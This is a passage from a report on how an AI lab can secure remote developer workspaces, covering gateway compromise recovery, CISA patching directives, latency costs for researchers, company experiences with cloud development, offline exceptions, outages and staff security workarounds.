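An integrity check of the gateway's files works like RAND's "gold image" comparison and can reveal an added web shell or a changed configuration file. The check is best done on a copy of the gateway's disk, using another computer, because an intruder with full control of the gateway can falsify the results of a check run there. Comparing files also misses malware that exists only in memory.

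Citrix gave customers a script to look for traces of the September attacks but warned that it might miss some compromises. According to Beaumont, the script worked only if the device still had its logs from the time of the attack, and many devices had probably overwritten them. The attackers had also run commands to delete their traces and used a different web shell on each device. A gateway that sends its logs to a separate system as it creates them would preserve much of this evidence.

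MITRE might have noticed the break-in in January if it had compared the Ivanti gateway with a clean copy. To find the hidden virtual machines, Crumpton and Clancy recommend comparing the list of registered machines with the list of those actually running on each hypervisor, and MITRE has published a script that does this. After consulting VMware's security team, they also recommend Secure Boot, which verifies the hypervisor's software as it starts. They say it would have blocked the altered startup script, though the attackers could still have used their hidden machines until the next restart.

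A company that has good reason to believe attackers controlled its gateway should replace the device instead of cleaning it. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, stresses that upgrading NetScaler doesn't remove an attacker or resolve the theft of credentials. When CISA issued an emergency directive on Cisco devices in 2025, its acting director likewise warned that attackers could stay on the device after breaking in.

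The company first isolates the gateway. If it is a virtual machine, Citrix advises taking a snapshot, which gives investigators a copy to study. Administrators then build a new gateway from a clean image, install the latest fixes, and issue new encryption keys and certificates. They also end all user sessions and replace every password and service credential that the old gateway stored or could have read. Restoring the old configuration without reviewing it can bring back an account or rule that the attackers added.

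The search for intruders has to cover everything the gateway could contact. If MITRE had replaced only its Ivanti device on 10 January, the attackers could have continued through their hidden virtual machines. For an AI company that already rebuilds its workspaces weekly, the hypervisors and the identity system will probably take the longest to rebuild. Limiting how many of these the gateway can reach reduces that work.

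### What CISA requires for edge devices

Two CISA directives from 2026 bear on gateways. They bind only US federal civilian agencies, but CISA encourages other organisations to follow them.

CISA's Directive 26-02, from February, covers edge devices that no longer receive security updates. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and the UK's NCSC, warns that state attackers use such devices to enter networks and stay there. Federal agencies must list their edge devices and replace unsupported ones within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). They must also update supported devices that run outdated software, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Directive Seeks to Address Security Risks From Unsupported Edge Devices* explains.

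This directive addresses attacks in which a state uses an old, well-known flaw that nobody will fix. Such attacks are easier than the MITRE breach, which the directive would not have prevented because Ivanti still supported the product. An AI company can meet the same standard by recording when support ends for each gateway it buys and ordering the replacement well before then. A company with only one or two gateways would struggle to justify waiting 18 months.

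Directive 26-04, from June, sets deadlines for fixing flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria:

- The vulnerable system is exposed to the public internet.
- Attackers are already using the flaw.
- An attacker can fully automate the attack.
- The attack gives control of the system.

If a flaw meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone broke in before the fix. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says three of the four are enough and earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. CVE-2026-88771 appears to meet all four. The check matters as much as the deadline because, as CISA notes, a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

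Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch within three days. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. CISA expects the work to be manageable because few flaws are so urgent. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

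Even three days may be too slow for a gateway. Mass attacks through CVE-2026-88771 were under way two days after Citrix released the fix, so an agency that used its full three days would have been exposed to them for at least a day. An AI company with a single pair of gateways has a much easier job than a government department and could aim to patch within 24 hours. It can update one gateway while staff use the other, then switch.

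### A gateway plan for the 200-person lab

The hypothetical lab could use separate gateways for its open and research workspaces. The 110 researchers with private code would connect through a relay, so the lab would have no public listener for their workspaces. Each workspace would require its own hardware-key signature. A firewall would let each gateway contact only the connection broker and the workspaces, leaving it no route to the hypervisors, the identity system or the stored logs. The guarded room for model weights has no outside connections, so it needs no gateway.

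The lab would keep a clean gateway image ready and, twice a year, practise replacing the gateway with one built from that image. Administrators would also end all sessions and change the gateway's keys during the drill, because a forgotten service that relies on an old key is easier to fix then than during an attack.

The gateway for the open workspaces can be an ordinary one with a public listener, as long as it is patched within a day. Attackers who get in will find code and models that anyone can download. Any passwords and tokens they steal won't work on the research workspaces, because each account works in only one class of workspace.

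## Latency and the cost to machine learning researchers

A researcher who works through the lab's relay may experience latency, a delay between pressing a key and seeing the result while the signal travels to the data centre and back. How much this slows her work depends on the distance, the access method and the task. In machine learning, it often matters less than the time she spends waiting for a workspace or for a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models.

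### The delay of one keystroke

Under pixel streaming, the delay between pressing a key and seeing the letter has six parts:

delay = input + network round trip + server work + encoding + decoding + display

Input is the time the keyboard and the laptop's software take to register the key and send it. The network round trip is the time the keystroke takes to reach the server plus the time the image takes to come back. On the server, the editor inserts the letter and redraws its window. The server then captures and compresses the changed part of the screen (encoding), and the laptop decompresses it (decoding). Finally, the monitor shows the new image at its next refresh. At 60 refreshes a second, one comes every 17 milliseconds, so the image waits about 8 milliseconds on average.

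A remote IDE displays typing without waiting for the server (local echo). The table compares the two methods for workspaces with round trips of 20, 70 and 150 milliseconds. The other figures in the table are plausible assumptions for office equipment, not measurements.

| Step (milliseconds) | Pixel streaming, 20 ms away | Pixel streaming, 70 ms away | Pixel streaming, 150 ms away | Remote IDE, any distance |
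|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Network round trip | 20 | 70 | 150 | 0 |
| Editor's work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Encoding | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Decoding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Display | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 205 | 35 |

Someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds. With a delay of 125 milliseconds, each letter usually appears before she presses the next key, but with a delay of 205 milliseconds, the screen is always about one letter behind her typing.

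The 35-millisecond delay for a remote IDE applies only to what the laptop can do alone, such as inserting text and scrolling through an open file. Code suggestions usually come from the server. If the server takes 50 milliseconds to prepare them, they appear after 105, 155 or 235 milliseconds, depending on how far away the server is.

Pixel streaming can be faster than a remote IDE for tools that exchange many messages. When a debugger pauses a program, for example, the editor requests the list of running functions, then their variables, then the variables' values. It often needs one response before it can send the next request. In a remote IDE with a 70-millisecond round trip to the workspace, four such exchanges take 280 milliseconds. With pixel streaming, the editor and debugger both run in the data centre, so only the keystroke and the final image have to travel the full distance.

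Scrolling adds more delay with pixel streaming because it redraws most of the window. At 10 megabits per second, a 200-kilobyte compressed image takes 160 milliseconds to arrive, on top of the delays in the table. A remote IDE already has the file's text on the laptop and can scroll without contacting the server.

### What the latency studies measured

*Quantifying interactive user experience on thin clients* (Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan, 2006) found that thin clients work well on a near-ideal network but that their adequacy varies greatly with the application and the connection. *The Case for VM-Based Cloudlets in Mobile Computing* (Satyanarayanan, Bahl and colleagues, 2009) reprints results from that work for the photo editor GIMP. GIMP ran on a server, and VNC, a pixel-streaming system, carried its screen over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The table shows how long 3,318 interactions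 took at each network delay.

| Network round trip | Response under 150 ms | 150 ms to 1 second | Over 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 20 ms | 96.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 66 ms | 81.7% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 ms | 69.2% | 29.3% | 1.5% |

Satyanarayanan and colleagues call a response "crisp" if it takes less than 150 milliseconds, a threshold they take from long-established usability guidelines. In their test of photo editing over VNC, nearly one response in five took longer than that when network latency was 66 milliseconds. Code editing probably does better, because it changes less of the screen and newer protocols compress text more efficiently than VNC did.

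If a company wants pixel streaming to respond to every keystroke in under 150 milliseconds, the assumptions in the first table leave 95 milliseconds for the network. Satyanarayanan and colleagues also list round trips measured on Internet2, a fast American research network, including 85 milliseconds from Berkeley to New York and 116 from Pittsburgh to Dublin. On those figures, a single data centre could just about serve both American coasts, but one in Pittsburgh would be too far away for staff in Dublin.

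A home connection adds to these times, and so can the gateway. If the laptop and the workspace each have a 40-millisecond round trip to the relay, the full round trip takes 80 milliseconds even when both are in the same city. The company should therefore choose a relay near its staff or its data centre, and measure the delay from employees' homes.

Moving 3D graphics need even lower latency. In an experiment that Satyanarayanan and colleagues describe, a 33-millisecond round trip considerably reduced the frame rate of a visualisation program. VNC skipped frames to keep up, which made the motion jerky. They add that sending every frame makes the program feel sluggish instead.

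#### Predicting what a terminal will show

Users of a plain SSH terminal normally wait for the server to return each letter they type. *Mosh* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2012) describes a replacement for SSH sessions that adds local echo. The laptop and server both keep a copy of the terminal screen. When the user types a letter, Mosh predicts that it will appear at the cursor. Mosh waits until the server confirms a prediction on the current line, then displays later letters on that line immediately.

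This caution keeps passwords off the screen, because servers don't send back the characters typed at a password prompt. Mosh underlines predictions that have been unconfirmed for more than 100 milliseconds and removes wrong ones within one round trip.

Winstein and Balakrishnan tested Mosh using about 40 hours of ordinary terminal use from six people, including 9,986 keystrokes. They replayed these sessions through SSH and Mosh over a 3G connection with a round trip of about half a second. Mosh cut the median response time from 503 milliseconds to about 5, but the mean only from 515 to 173. Mosh displayed about 70% of keystrokes immediately and got 0.9% wrong. It couldn't predict the effect of commands such as moving to the next email, so those took about as long as with SSH.

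The mean is a better guide to what a researcher would gain, because she still has to wait for nearly a third of her keystrokes. The mean would also improve less on a good connection. With a 70-millisecond round trip and the same assumptions as before, plain SSH takes about 105 milliseconds per keystroke, and Mosh would reduce the mean to about 56 milliseconds if it again predicted 70% of keystrokes.

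Mosh also helps researchers watch a training job. When a program prints faster than the connection can carry, Mosh skips old screens, so Control-C stops a flood of log lines within about one round trip. It sends only the visible screen, which leaves less scrollback on the laptop. However, Mosh logs in through SSH and then switches to UDP, which a gateway that carries only SSH would block.

The experiments with GIMP and Mosh measured how quickly computers responded, so a lab can't use them to determine how much research it would lose at 70 or 150 milliseconds of latency.

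### What large firms report

Several large firms have described how their programmers work in remote development environments. Almost all the figures come from the firms themselves, and GitHub published its account on the day it began selling the product it described to more customers.

#### Start-up times and speed

GitHub (2021) reported that a new remote workspace for its main repository took 45 minutes to start. Downloading the repository, which was almost 13 gigabytes, accounted for 20 of those minutes. GitHub cut the download to 90 seconds by fetching only the latest version at first and adding the history later. It also began building an image every night with the required software already installed. These two changes and some smaller ones reduced the total startup time to five minutes.

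GitHub then kept a pool of workspaces already running, so an engineer could get one in 10 seconds, compared with half a day to set up a new laptop. In GitHub's *Prebuilding codespaces is generally available* (2022), a manager at the software company Vanta says the same feature cut set-up for new developers from two days to a minute.

Uber's *Devpod* (2022) reports that its remote workspaces take two to three minutes to start and offer up to 48 processor cores and 96 gigabytes of memory. The workspaces completed typical builds (turning source code into a working program) 1.8 times as fast as laptops, and the longest builds 2.5 times as fast.

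In Uber's workspaces, a common version-control command also took less than four seconds in nearly all cases, in a repository of more than 70 million lines. The same command was getting slower on laptops until Uber changed how the laptops tracked and downloaded files. Some of the apparent advantage of remote work therefore came from software improvements that also helped laptops.

#### Adoption

Most Google developers reach the company's shared code repository through a system called Clients in the Cloud, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016). The paper reports that 95% of Google's software developers used the repository, which contained about a billion files. *How Google Built Cider* (2026), a summary article, describes an editor that combines the VS Code interface with Google's own servers. According to the article,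 the editor's share of development in the main codebase rose from zero in 2020 to 80% by 2023.

GitHub made remote workspaces the default for its main website's code. The host of The Changelog, a software podcast, said about 600 engineers had moved to them. At Uber, more than 60% of software engineers had adopted remote workspaces by November 2022.

Uber describes its adoption of remote development as organic, so the engineers with the most to gain probably switched first. The remaining 40% may include people whose work would suffer if they switched, and an AI lab with a remote-only rule would have to move them too. Engineers praised the faster builds in Uber's satisfaction surveys, but those surveys don't show how a compulsory move would go.

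#### Complaints and reversals

Users complained about latency in Uber's early browser-based editors, and later ones had stability problems. Android developers could build their apps faster but had no emulator or phone connected to the remote workspace for testing. Uber also hoped to make the remote drive appear on the laptop so that people could move files easily, but a lab that wants to keep code off laptops can't do this.

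GitHub's website wouldn't run in the first remote workspaces, because its set-up scripts had accumulated 14 years of assumptions about Macs. Some engineers didn't want to give up Vim or Emacs for a graphical editor, so GitHub added SSH access.

Shopify's *The Journey to Cloud Development* explains that its large applications had outgrown developers' laptops. Early users disliked the first remote environment, released in 2020, because they had to edit code in one container and run it in another. The second version spread widely, but users had to understand too much about how its parts fitted together. A third version, which felt more like a single Linux computer, replaced it by January 2022. Developers still lost trust when the system moved their workspaces between machines.

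In *Nix-based development environments at Shopify (reprise)*, Heinrichs (2025) says that Shopify moved back from cloud to local development over the previous year. InfoQ's *Developer Experience at Lyft* (2022) reports a similar return at the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose tools worked less well as the number of separate services grew. Fullscript's *Local-First Dev Environments at (Medium) Scale* says that the company had maintained both cloud and local environments, and that support requests dropped after it decided to prioritize local ones.

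These firms could go back to laptops because they had adopted remote development mainly for speed and convenience. A lab that adopts it to protect code would lose that protection by going back, so it needs a permanent team to maintain the workspaces. Even with such a team, Shopify needed three versions of its workspaces.

None of these accounts reports a controlled trial, and none measures what machine learning researchers produce under a remote-only rule. Uber had a workspace image for machine learning but didn't report separate results for it. The firms show that thousands of programmers can work this way, but a lab can't use their figures to predict how much more or less its own researchers would produce.

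### Machine learning work, task by task

#### Work that is already remote

Large training jobs run on a cluster whether the researcher uses a laptop or a remote workspace. An extra 150 milliseconds when she submits a six-hour job makes no practical difference.

Many researchers also use notebooks, which are documents that combine text, code and results and let the user run one block of code at a time. The notebook often opens in a browser while the code runs on a server. The browser displays typing immediately, and running a block adds a delay of about one network round trip. If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, someone who runs 200 blocks waits about 30 seconds longer per day.

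#### Work that gains

Large data files are much easier to handle from a workspace near the storage. Downloading a 100-gigabyte dataset takes more than two hours at 100 megabits per second, but 80 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Researchers can also start jobs without first uploading their code and data over a home connection.

Remote development can also speed up heavy computing tasks other than training. According to the blog post *Coding at Google* (2024), a complete build of the Chrome browser took 46 minutes on a powerful workstation and would take 6 minutes on 960 remote cores. Researchers who write custom GPU code may see a similar kind of improvement, but those who mostly edit short Python scripts won't, because these scripts normally need no build.

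#### Work that loses

Some researchers use their laptop's GPU to test a change on a small model before they submit it to the cluster. If the remote workspace has no GPU and each 30-second test has to wait five minutes in a queue, a researcher who runs ten tests a day spends 50 minutes waiting, which is probably far more time than they would lose to slow keystrokes.

The company can prevent this by reserving GPUs for short tests. If each of the hypothetical lab's 110 researchers uses one for an hour during an eight-hour day, they need about 14 on average. A pool of 25 would leave room for busy periods, as long as the scheduler blocks long jobs.

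Interactive debugging is usually slightly slower in a remote IDE. Stepping through a program 50 times, with four exchanges per step, takes an extra 14 seconds if the round trip is 70 milliseconds and 30 seconds if it is 150. These pauses may bother the researcher more than an equal delay elsewhere, because they come while she is trying to remember what the previous step did. But programs that use many GPUs never ran on her laptop, so she was already debugging those remotely.

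Static plots work well under pixel streaming, but rotating a 3D plot requires a new image for every small movement. Judging generated images or video is harder, because a lossy codec can add blur that looks like a fault in the model. The company can use a lossless display setting for still images, but staff who judge video may need a faster connection or a desk in the office.

A lab that works with phones or robots can keep a test bench next to the remote machines, but someone still has to go there to fix physical problems, such as a robot that has fallen over.

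### How coding agents change the cost

A researcher who uses a coding agent types less code and spends more time describing tasks and checking results. Shopify staff instruct an internal agent called River through public channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to the company's chief executive, Tobias Lütke (quoted in Willison, 2026). A delay of 150 milliseconds in reaching the agent's machine doesn't make such messages harder to write. The public channels are a poor model for a lab with secrets, though, because anyone at Shopify can search the conversations and join in.

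A coding agent avoids most of the network delay if it runs in the remote workspace. Suppose it takes 300 steps to read files, run tests and fix an error. If the agent ran on a laptop and each step needed a 150-millisecond round trip to the files, the network would add 45 seconds. Running the agent in the workspace removes almost all of that delay, though the delay matters less when nobody is watching each step.

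The reviewer still reads the result on the laptop's screen. A 600-line change fills 12 screens of 50 lines. Under pixel streaming from 70 milliseconds away at 10 megabits per second, each new screen takes about 285 milliseconds to appear, so she waits less than four seconds in total during a review that would probably involve at least ten minutes of reading. Moving a page at a time works well, but she may still find continuous scrolling unpleasant.

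Agents therefore make pixel streaming more acceptable for valuable code, since its biggest disadvantage is the delay when typing. A company that rejected it because of complaints about typing should try it again with researchers who now mostly direct agents. The trial should also include people who still write difficult code by hand, because they will notice the delay most.

Start-up time matters more, however. If each agent has its own virtual machine, a researcher who starts 20 tasks a day needs 20 machines. If each machine takes two and a half minutes to start, the agents wait a total of 50 minutes, compared with about three minutes if each takes 10 seconds. The researcher can do other work in the meantime, but several short interruptions may disrupt her work more than their length suggests.

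These estimates are inferred from how the tools work. Most of the company accounts above date from before coding agents did much of the typing, so they offer little evidence for or against the estimates.

### Remedies and their expected gains

The table uses the assumptions from the first table, except for GitHub's reported start-up times.

| Remedy | Example | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Workspaces in a nearby region | Round trip falls from 150 to 20 ms | 130 ms per keystroke under pixel streaming |
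| Local echo in a remote IDE | Replaces pixel streaming from 70 ms away | 90 ms per keystroke |
| Local echo in a terminal | Mosh replaces SSH from 70 ms away | About 50 ms per keystroke on average |
| GPU encoding | Compression time falls from 7 to 2 ms for text | 5 ms per keystroke, more for moving images |
| Prebuilt workspaces | GitHub's main repository | Start-up falls from 45 minutes to 10 seconds |

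The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why are Cloud Development Environments Spiking in Popularity, Now?* argues that remote workspaces make sense only when latency is low. Uber placed its workspaces in five regions, in Oregon, Virginia, the Netherlands, Mumbai and São Paulo, so that typing wouldn't feel sluggish. For an AI lab, each region adds another gateway to defend and another place that holds private code. The lab can limit this exposure by putting only workspaces near staff and keeping the weights and the training cluster at one site, since a long round trip matters little when submitting a job.

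Local echo reduces the delay researchers notice when typing, but a remote IDE exposes more code to the laptop than pixel streaming does. For the most valuable code, it is therefore better to keep pixel streaming and shorten the round trip than to switch to a remote IDE. Mosh provides local echo without this extra exposure because it needs only the visible characters to make its predictions.

GPU encoding makes little difference to typing, but it can make moving images much smoother. If the server's main processor needs 30 milliseconds to compress a full-screen image, the server can send at most 33 images a second. With a GPU that does the same work in 5 milliseconds, it can easily send 60 if the connection has enough bandwidth. A lab should buy GPU encoding first for people who work with video or 3D scenes.

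Prebuilt workspaces are probably the best investment for most researchers. GitHub suggests them for any project whose workspaces take more than two minutes to create. The hypothetical lab rebuilds its workspaces every week, so if each start took 45 minutes, its 110 researchers would wait about 82 hours a week in total. With 10-second starts, they would wait about 18 minutes in total. Prebuilt workspaces contain private code before anyone uses them, so the lab needs a separate pool for each project, and a workspace should receive credentials only when a researcher takes it over.

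### Measuring the cost in the 200-person lab

The published accounts don't establish how much a remote-only rule slows research, so the lab could measure this during its own move. It could choose 55 of the 110 researchers at random to move first and have the rest follow three months later. During those three months, it would compare how long each group takes to get from a proposed experiment to a first result. It should leave out the first few weeks, when people are still learning the new tools.

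Such a trial could detect only a large effect. If researchers' results typically differ from the average by 30%, a trial with two groups of 55 would usually detect a difference of about 16% but would probably miss one of 5%. Comparing each researcher's results with their own results from before the move would make the trial more sensitive.

The lab should also record the delays themselves, including the slowest 5% of keystrokes, because an hour of bad connection each afternoon can barely change the average. It should also record how long people wait for workspaces, test GPUs and file reviews. If those waits add up to more time than the delays, a faster display protocol won't recover much of the lost time.

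## Offline work, outages, exceptions and staff resistance

A researcher with a slow connection can keep working, but on a flight without internet she loses access to her editor, her code, the job scheduler and the company's internal documents. Training jobs already on the cluster keep running. If the company hasn't decided what staff may do offline, she has to decide for herself before the flight, and the easiest solution is to copy the whole repository to her laptop.

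### Sorting the work

| Category | Examples | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Starting a training run, debugging private training code, reviewing a colleague's changes | A workspace that keeps her work open until she reconnects |
| Can use low-sensitivity material | Reading published papers, improving a public code library, trying an idea on a public model | A synced copy of her open workspace |
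| Needs an approved exception | Testing private code on equipment at a site with no internet | Named files on a loan laptop |

Most offline work fits the first two categories. If each of the hypothetical lab's 110 researchers spends six working hours offline on each of four trips a year, the lab loses 2,640 hours, or about 1.3% of its researchers' working time. It loses half as much if they can spend half of those hours on low-sensitivity material.

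Model weights should never qualify for an exception, and neither should a document that explains an unpublished training technique, however short it is.

### How an exception works

A request to copy files to a laptop lists each file, because a folder or repository usually contains things the task doesn't need. Someone who knows the project and someone from the security team both approve the list. The company then exports the current versions without the project's history. A log kept off the laptop records each file and its hash, the device, the reason and the expiry time.

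The files go onto an encrypted laptop that the company manages and lends out for such trips. A laptop without a connection can't receive a command to delete them, so the expiry has to run on the laptop itself. The management software can keep the files in a separate encrypted volume and destroy the volume's key at the set time. The user shouldn't have administrator rights, or she could set the clock back. A thief can stop the timer by leaving the laptop off, but then has only encrypted data.

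Deleting the copy may not be enough to remove it. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a study of one multinational company, quotes an employee who moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it. Deletion often removes only the drive's record of where a file is, so someone who finds the stick may be able to recover the contents. If a drive is encrypted, destroying the key avoids this problem. The security team should also look for backups and records of connected USB devices, then erase the laptop and reinstall it from a clean image. These steps can show that the laptop no longer holds the files, but they cannot rule out that someone photographed them.

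#### A request the lab approves

On Wednesday and Thursday, an engineer needs to test motion-control code on a robot in a partner's warehouse that has no usable connection. On Monday morning she asks for 14 files totalling 180 kilobytes. Her project lead removes two that describe how the lab collects its training data, because the test doesn't use them. He and the security engineer on duty approve the other 12 for use until noon on Friday.

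She brings the laptop back on Friday morning with changes to three files. The changes go through the same review as code from an outside contributor, since the laptop has been on another company's premises. The security engineer then confirms that the software has destroyed the key, checks the USB records, erases the laptop and closes the log entry.

#### A request the lab refuses

A researcher with an 11-hour flight to a conference asks for a clone of the main training repository and a checkpoint of the main model so he can look for a bug on the way. Copying the checkpoint to his laptop would break the rule on weights. The bug can wait a day, the clone contains far more code than he could read on the flight, and a border officer might make him unlock the laptop.

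The approver suggests that he take a public model and the lab's public library instead. Before he leaves, he can ask a coding agent in the remote workspace to reproduce the bug, then read the results when he lands. Offering an alternative like this makes a refusal easier to accept and makes him less likely to copy the files without permission.

### When everyone loses the connection

A failure of the gateway, the login system or the cloud region can stop the whole lab from working, not just one researcher on a flight. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes such a failure in the company's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. One copy of a program that manages network addresses had fallen behind and replaced the current settings with old ones, which another copy then deleted as out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS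 services depend on, without an address.

Suppose the 200-person lab ran its workspaces and login system in that region. Sign-in through AWS's Identity Center failed from 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. Pacific time. New virtual machines didn't launch normally until 10:36 a.m., and some of them had connection problems until 1:50 p.m. Machines that were already running stayed healthy.

The table shows the estimated staff hours lost if all 200 people work from nine to five in one city. The last two columns assume that everyone needs a new workspace that morning and that no new workspace is usable before the time shown.

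| Office | Existing workspaces still running | New workspaces work from 10:36 a.m. Pacific | New workspaces work from 1:50 p.m. Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 83 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| New York | 0 | 920 | 1,567 |
| San Francisco | 0 | 320 | 967 |

These figures count hours without a workspace, and staff could spend some of those hours on low-sensitivity work or meetings. But the figures in the first column may be too low. Some AWS load balancers, which spread connections across machines, had errors until 2:09 p.m., and a gateway behind one of them could have dropped sessions. AWS's service for issuing temporary credentials also had problems from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m., long enough for every one-hour token in the lab to expire.

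Staff lose more time to small everyday delays than to outages, even if outages take 920 hours. If each of the 200 people waits five minutes a day for a workspace to start, the lab loses that much time in 55 working days. A lab with a limited budget should probably fix slow start-up first, even though outages are more visible.

The difference between the columns suggests that staggering workspace rebuilds is an easy way to limit the time lost in an outage. The outage fell on a Monday, when a lab that rebuilds all its workspaces every weekend might have needed 200 new machines. If the lab had spread the rebuilds over five nights, only 40 people would have needed a new machine that day, and the New York estimate would have fallen from 920 hours to 184. Keeping each old workspace until its replacement has started would reduce the loss further.

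An Azure outage in February 2026 followed the same pattern. Customers couldn't deploy or scale virtual machines in several regions, according to Singal's *Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours* (2026). *Outage in Omnissa Access* (IsDown, 2026) reports that the virtual-desktop provider Omnissa had trouble launching new sessions for about nine hours, but reported early on that active ones were unaffected. Outages can also affect running machines. In May 2026, a cooling failure at an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia affected virtual machines and their attached disks, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). The lab therefore needs an encrypted backup of its repositories in another region.

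A gateway and its backup can fail together. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure on 30 September 2026 in which many gateway updates resumed at once and overloaded the service that supplies gateway settings. Some gateways restarted without their routing information, but the system marked them healthy and then updated their backups, so neither worked. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to get new settings, the affected gateways went back to the last good settings they had stored locally.

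Microsoft says customers could not have done anything about this incident. A lab that runs its own gateways can avoid the same mistake by updating one gateway and making a real test connection through it before updating the second. This check takes a minute or two, so there is time for it even during emergency patching.

Services from different suppliers may also fail together. Cloudflare (2025) reported that Access and WARP, two products companies use to connect remote staff, failed for nearly two and a half hours on 12 June 2025, partly because another company's cloud had an outage. On 16 July 2026, some users of Siteimprove, a software company, couldn't log in for about two hours because trouble at a large cloud company had caused its outside login provider to fail (Siteimprove, 2026). A lab should ask its relay and login providers which clouds they depend on, and avoid using those clouds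 for its emergency route.

### An emergency route

During an outage, an administrator under pressure may open a direct connection to the workspaces and forget to close it. When Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025, some customers temporarily routed their websites around it. Experts warned that this may have exposed those customers to attacks Cloudflare normally blocks (Krebs on Security, 2025). *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the outage began with a change to database permissions, not an attack.

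The lab should build its emergency route in advance and keep it switched off until it is needed. The route uses a different gateway product, so it is also available if a security flaw forces the lab to disconnect the main gateway. It checks hardware keys itself, without the usual login provider. The lab registers the keys in advance for ten people, such as those who look after long training runs and the security staff on call. These people can reach the job scheduler and a few workspaces, but not the hypervisors or the weights.

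Two of four designated people have to approve opening the route, each with their own key. It closes automatically after eight hours, and any attempt to use it while it is closed raises an alert. The lab patches the route on the same schedule as the main gateway. It also tests the route every three months, because one that nobody has used for a year probably won't work.

The checks on this route have to be at least as strict as the normal ones. Otherwise an attacker could disable the main gateway to force staff onto a route that is easier to attack. For the same reason, the lab shouldn't extend the route to all 200 people. The other 190 can use low-sensitivity material or, if the lab has a wired link from its office to the data centre, work from the office.

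### Why staff work around security rules

An exception procedure helps only if staff use it. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves, and on those they saw for the organisation.

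Beautement and colleagues compare people's willingness to comply with security rules to a financial budget. They found that people follow security practices up to a point, after which compliance declines. Because every demand draws on the same budget, staff who already touch a hardware key 20 times a day may bypass a slow file review that they would have accepted on its own. Before introducing remote workspaces, a company could drop rules that protect little, such as frequent password changes for people who log in with hardware keys.

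Seventeen interviews can suggest how people make such decisions, but not how many minutes a day they will tolerate. That limit probably also varies from person to person and changes when people see a reason for the rule.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews, each lasting about 50 minutes, with employees of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. The company invited staff through its newsletter and promised not to identify or follow up anyone who took part. The interviewers asked about security policies in general and didn't press people to admit breaking them.

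All 118 people understood that they handled important information, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Many still broke the rules. Kirlappos and colleagues call this "shadow security". People who think they can't do their work while following the official policy create their own substitute, which they believe is reasonably safe.

| What employees described | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
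| Security that blocked their main task | 53 |
| Using unofficial methods when this happened | 43 |
| Finding their own solution because IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 |
| Using a colleague's account | 13 |
| Keeping local copies of files because of problems with the remote connection | 12 |

The 12 people with local copies matter most for a remote working setup, since they had recreated the problem it is meant to solve. A similar share of the lab's researchers would be 11 people. One of the 12 explained that the network was slow and the files were large, so staff moved them to their laptops during the day and put them back in the evening. Shared accounts also had an ordinary cause. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months because he didn't get his own access until he was about to leave.

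The numbers count people who mentioned something in a loosely structured interview. They may understate how common each habit was, because some people probably kept quiet, but those who volunteered may have had more complaints than their colleagues. The interviews also come from one company and are more than a decade old. Kirlappos (2016) later extended the research to a second large organisation, bringing the total to 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses, and again described employees making their own arrangements when official security created too much work for them.

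A remote workspace can block some of these workarounds. But a researcher who can't download a file may photograph it or retype the important part into a personal note, where the lab can't see it. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls can prevent workarounds but cause resentment. The lab should therefore answer exception requests within half a working day and look at why people make them. If three teams ask for the same kind of file every week, changing the workspace is better than approving the request each time.

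### Would researchers accept it?

Some developers already work under much stricter conditions. One developer, who had served in the Israeli military, spent about six years programming on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. The developer argues that AI companies should also work on air-gapped networks, to protect their techniques as well as their weights. The developer agrees that such work is annoying but says it is doable, and that a company can do a lot to make it more comfortable.

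The developer's best argument for starting early is that it can let people work from home at first and try out solutions, such as a secure office closer to where they live. If it waits until the threat is urgent, its security staff will be too busy to experiment and will ban working from home.

This is one person's experience, without any measure of how much slower the work was. Military developers also can't usually leave for a competitor with better tools, as AI researchers can. But an air-gapped network is more restrictive than a remote workspace, which still lets researchers browse the web in a separate session and work from home. The six years on an air-gapped network are therefore some evidence that a remote workspace is bearable.

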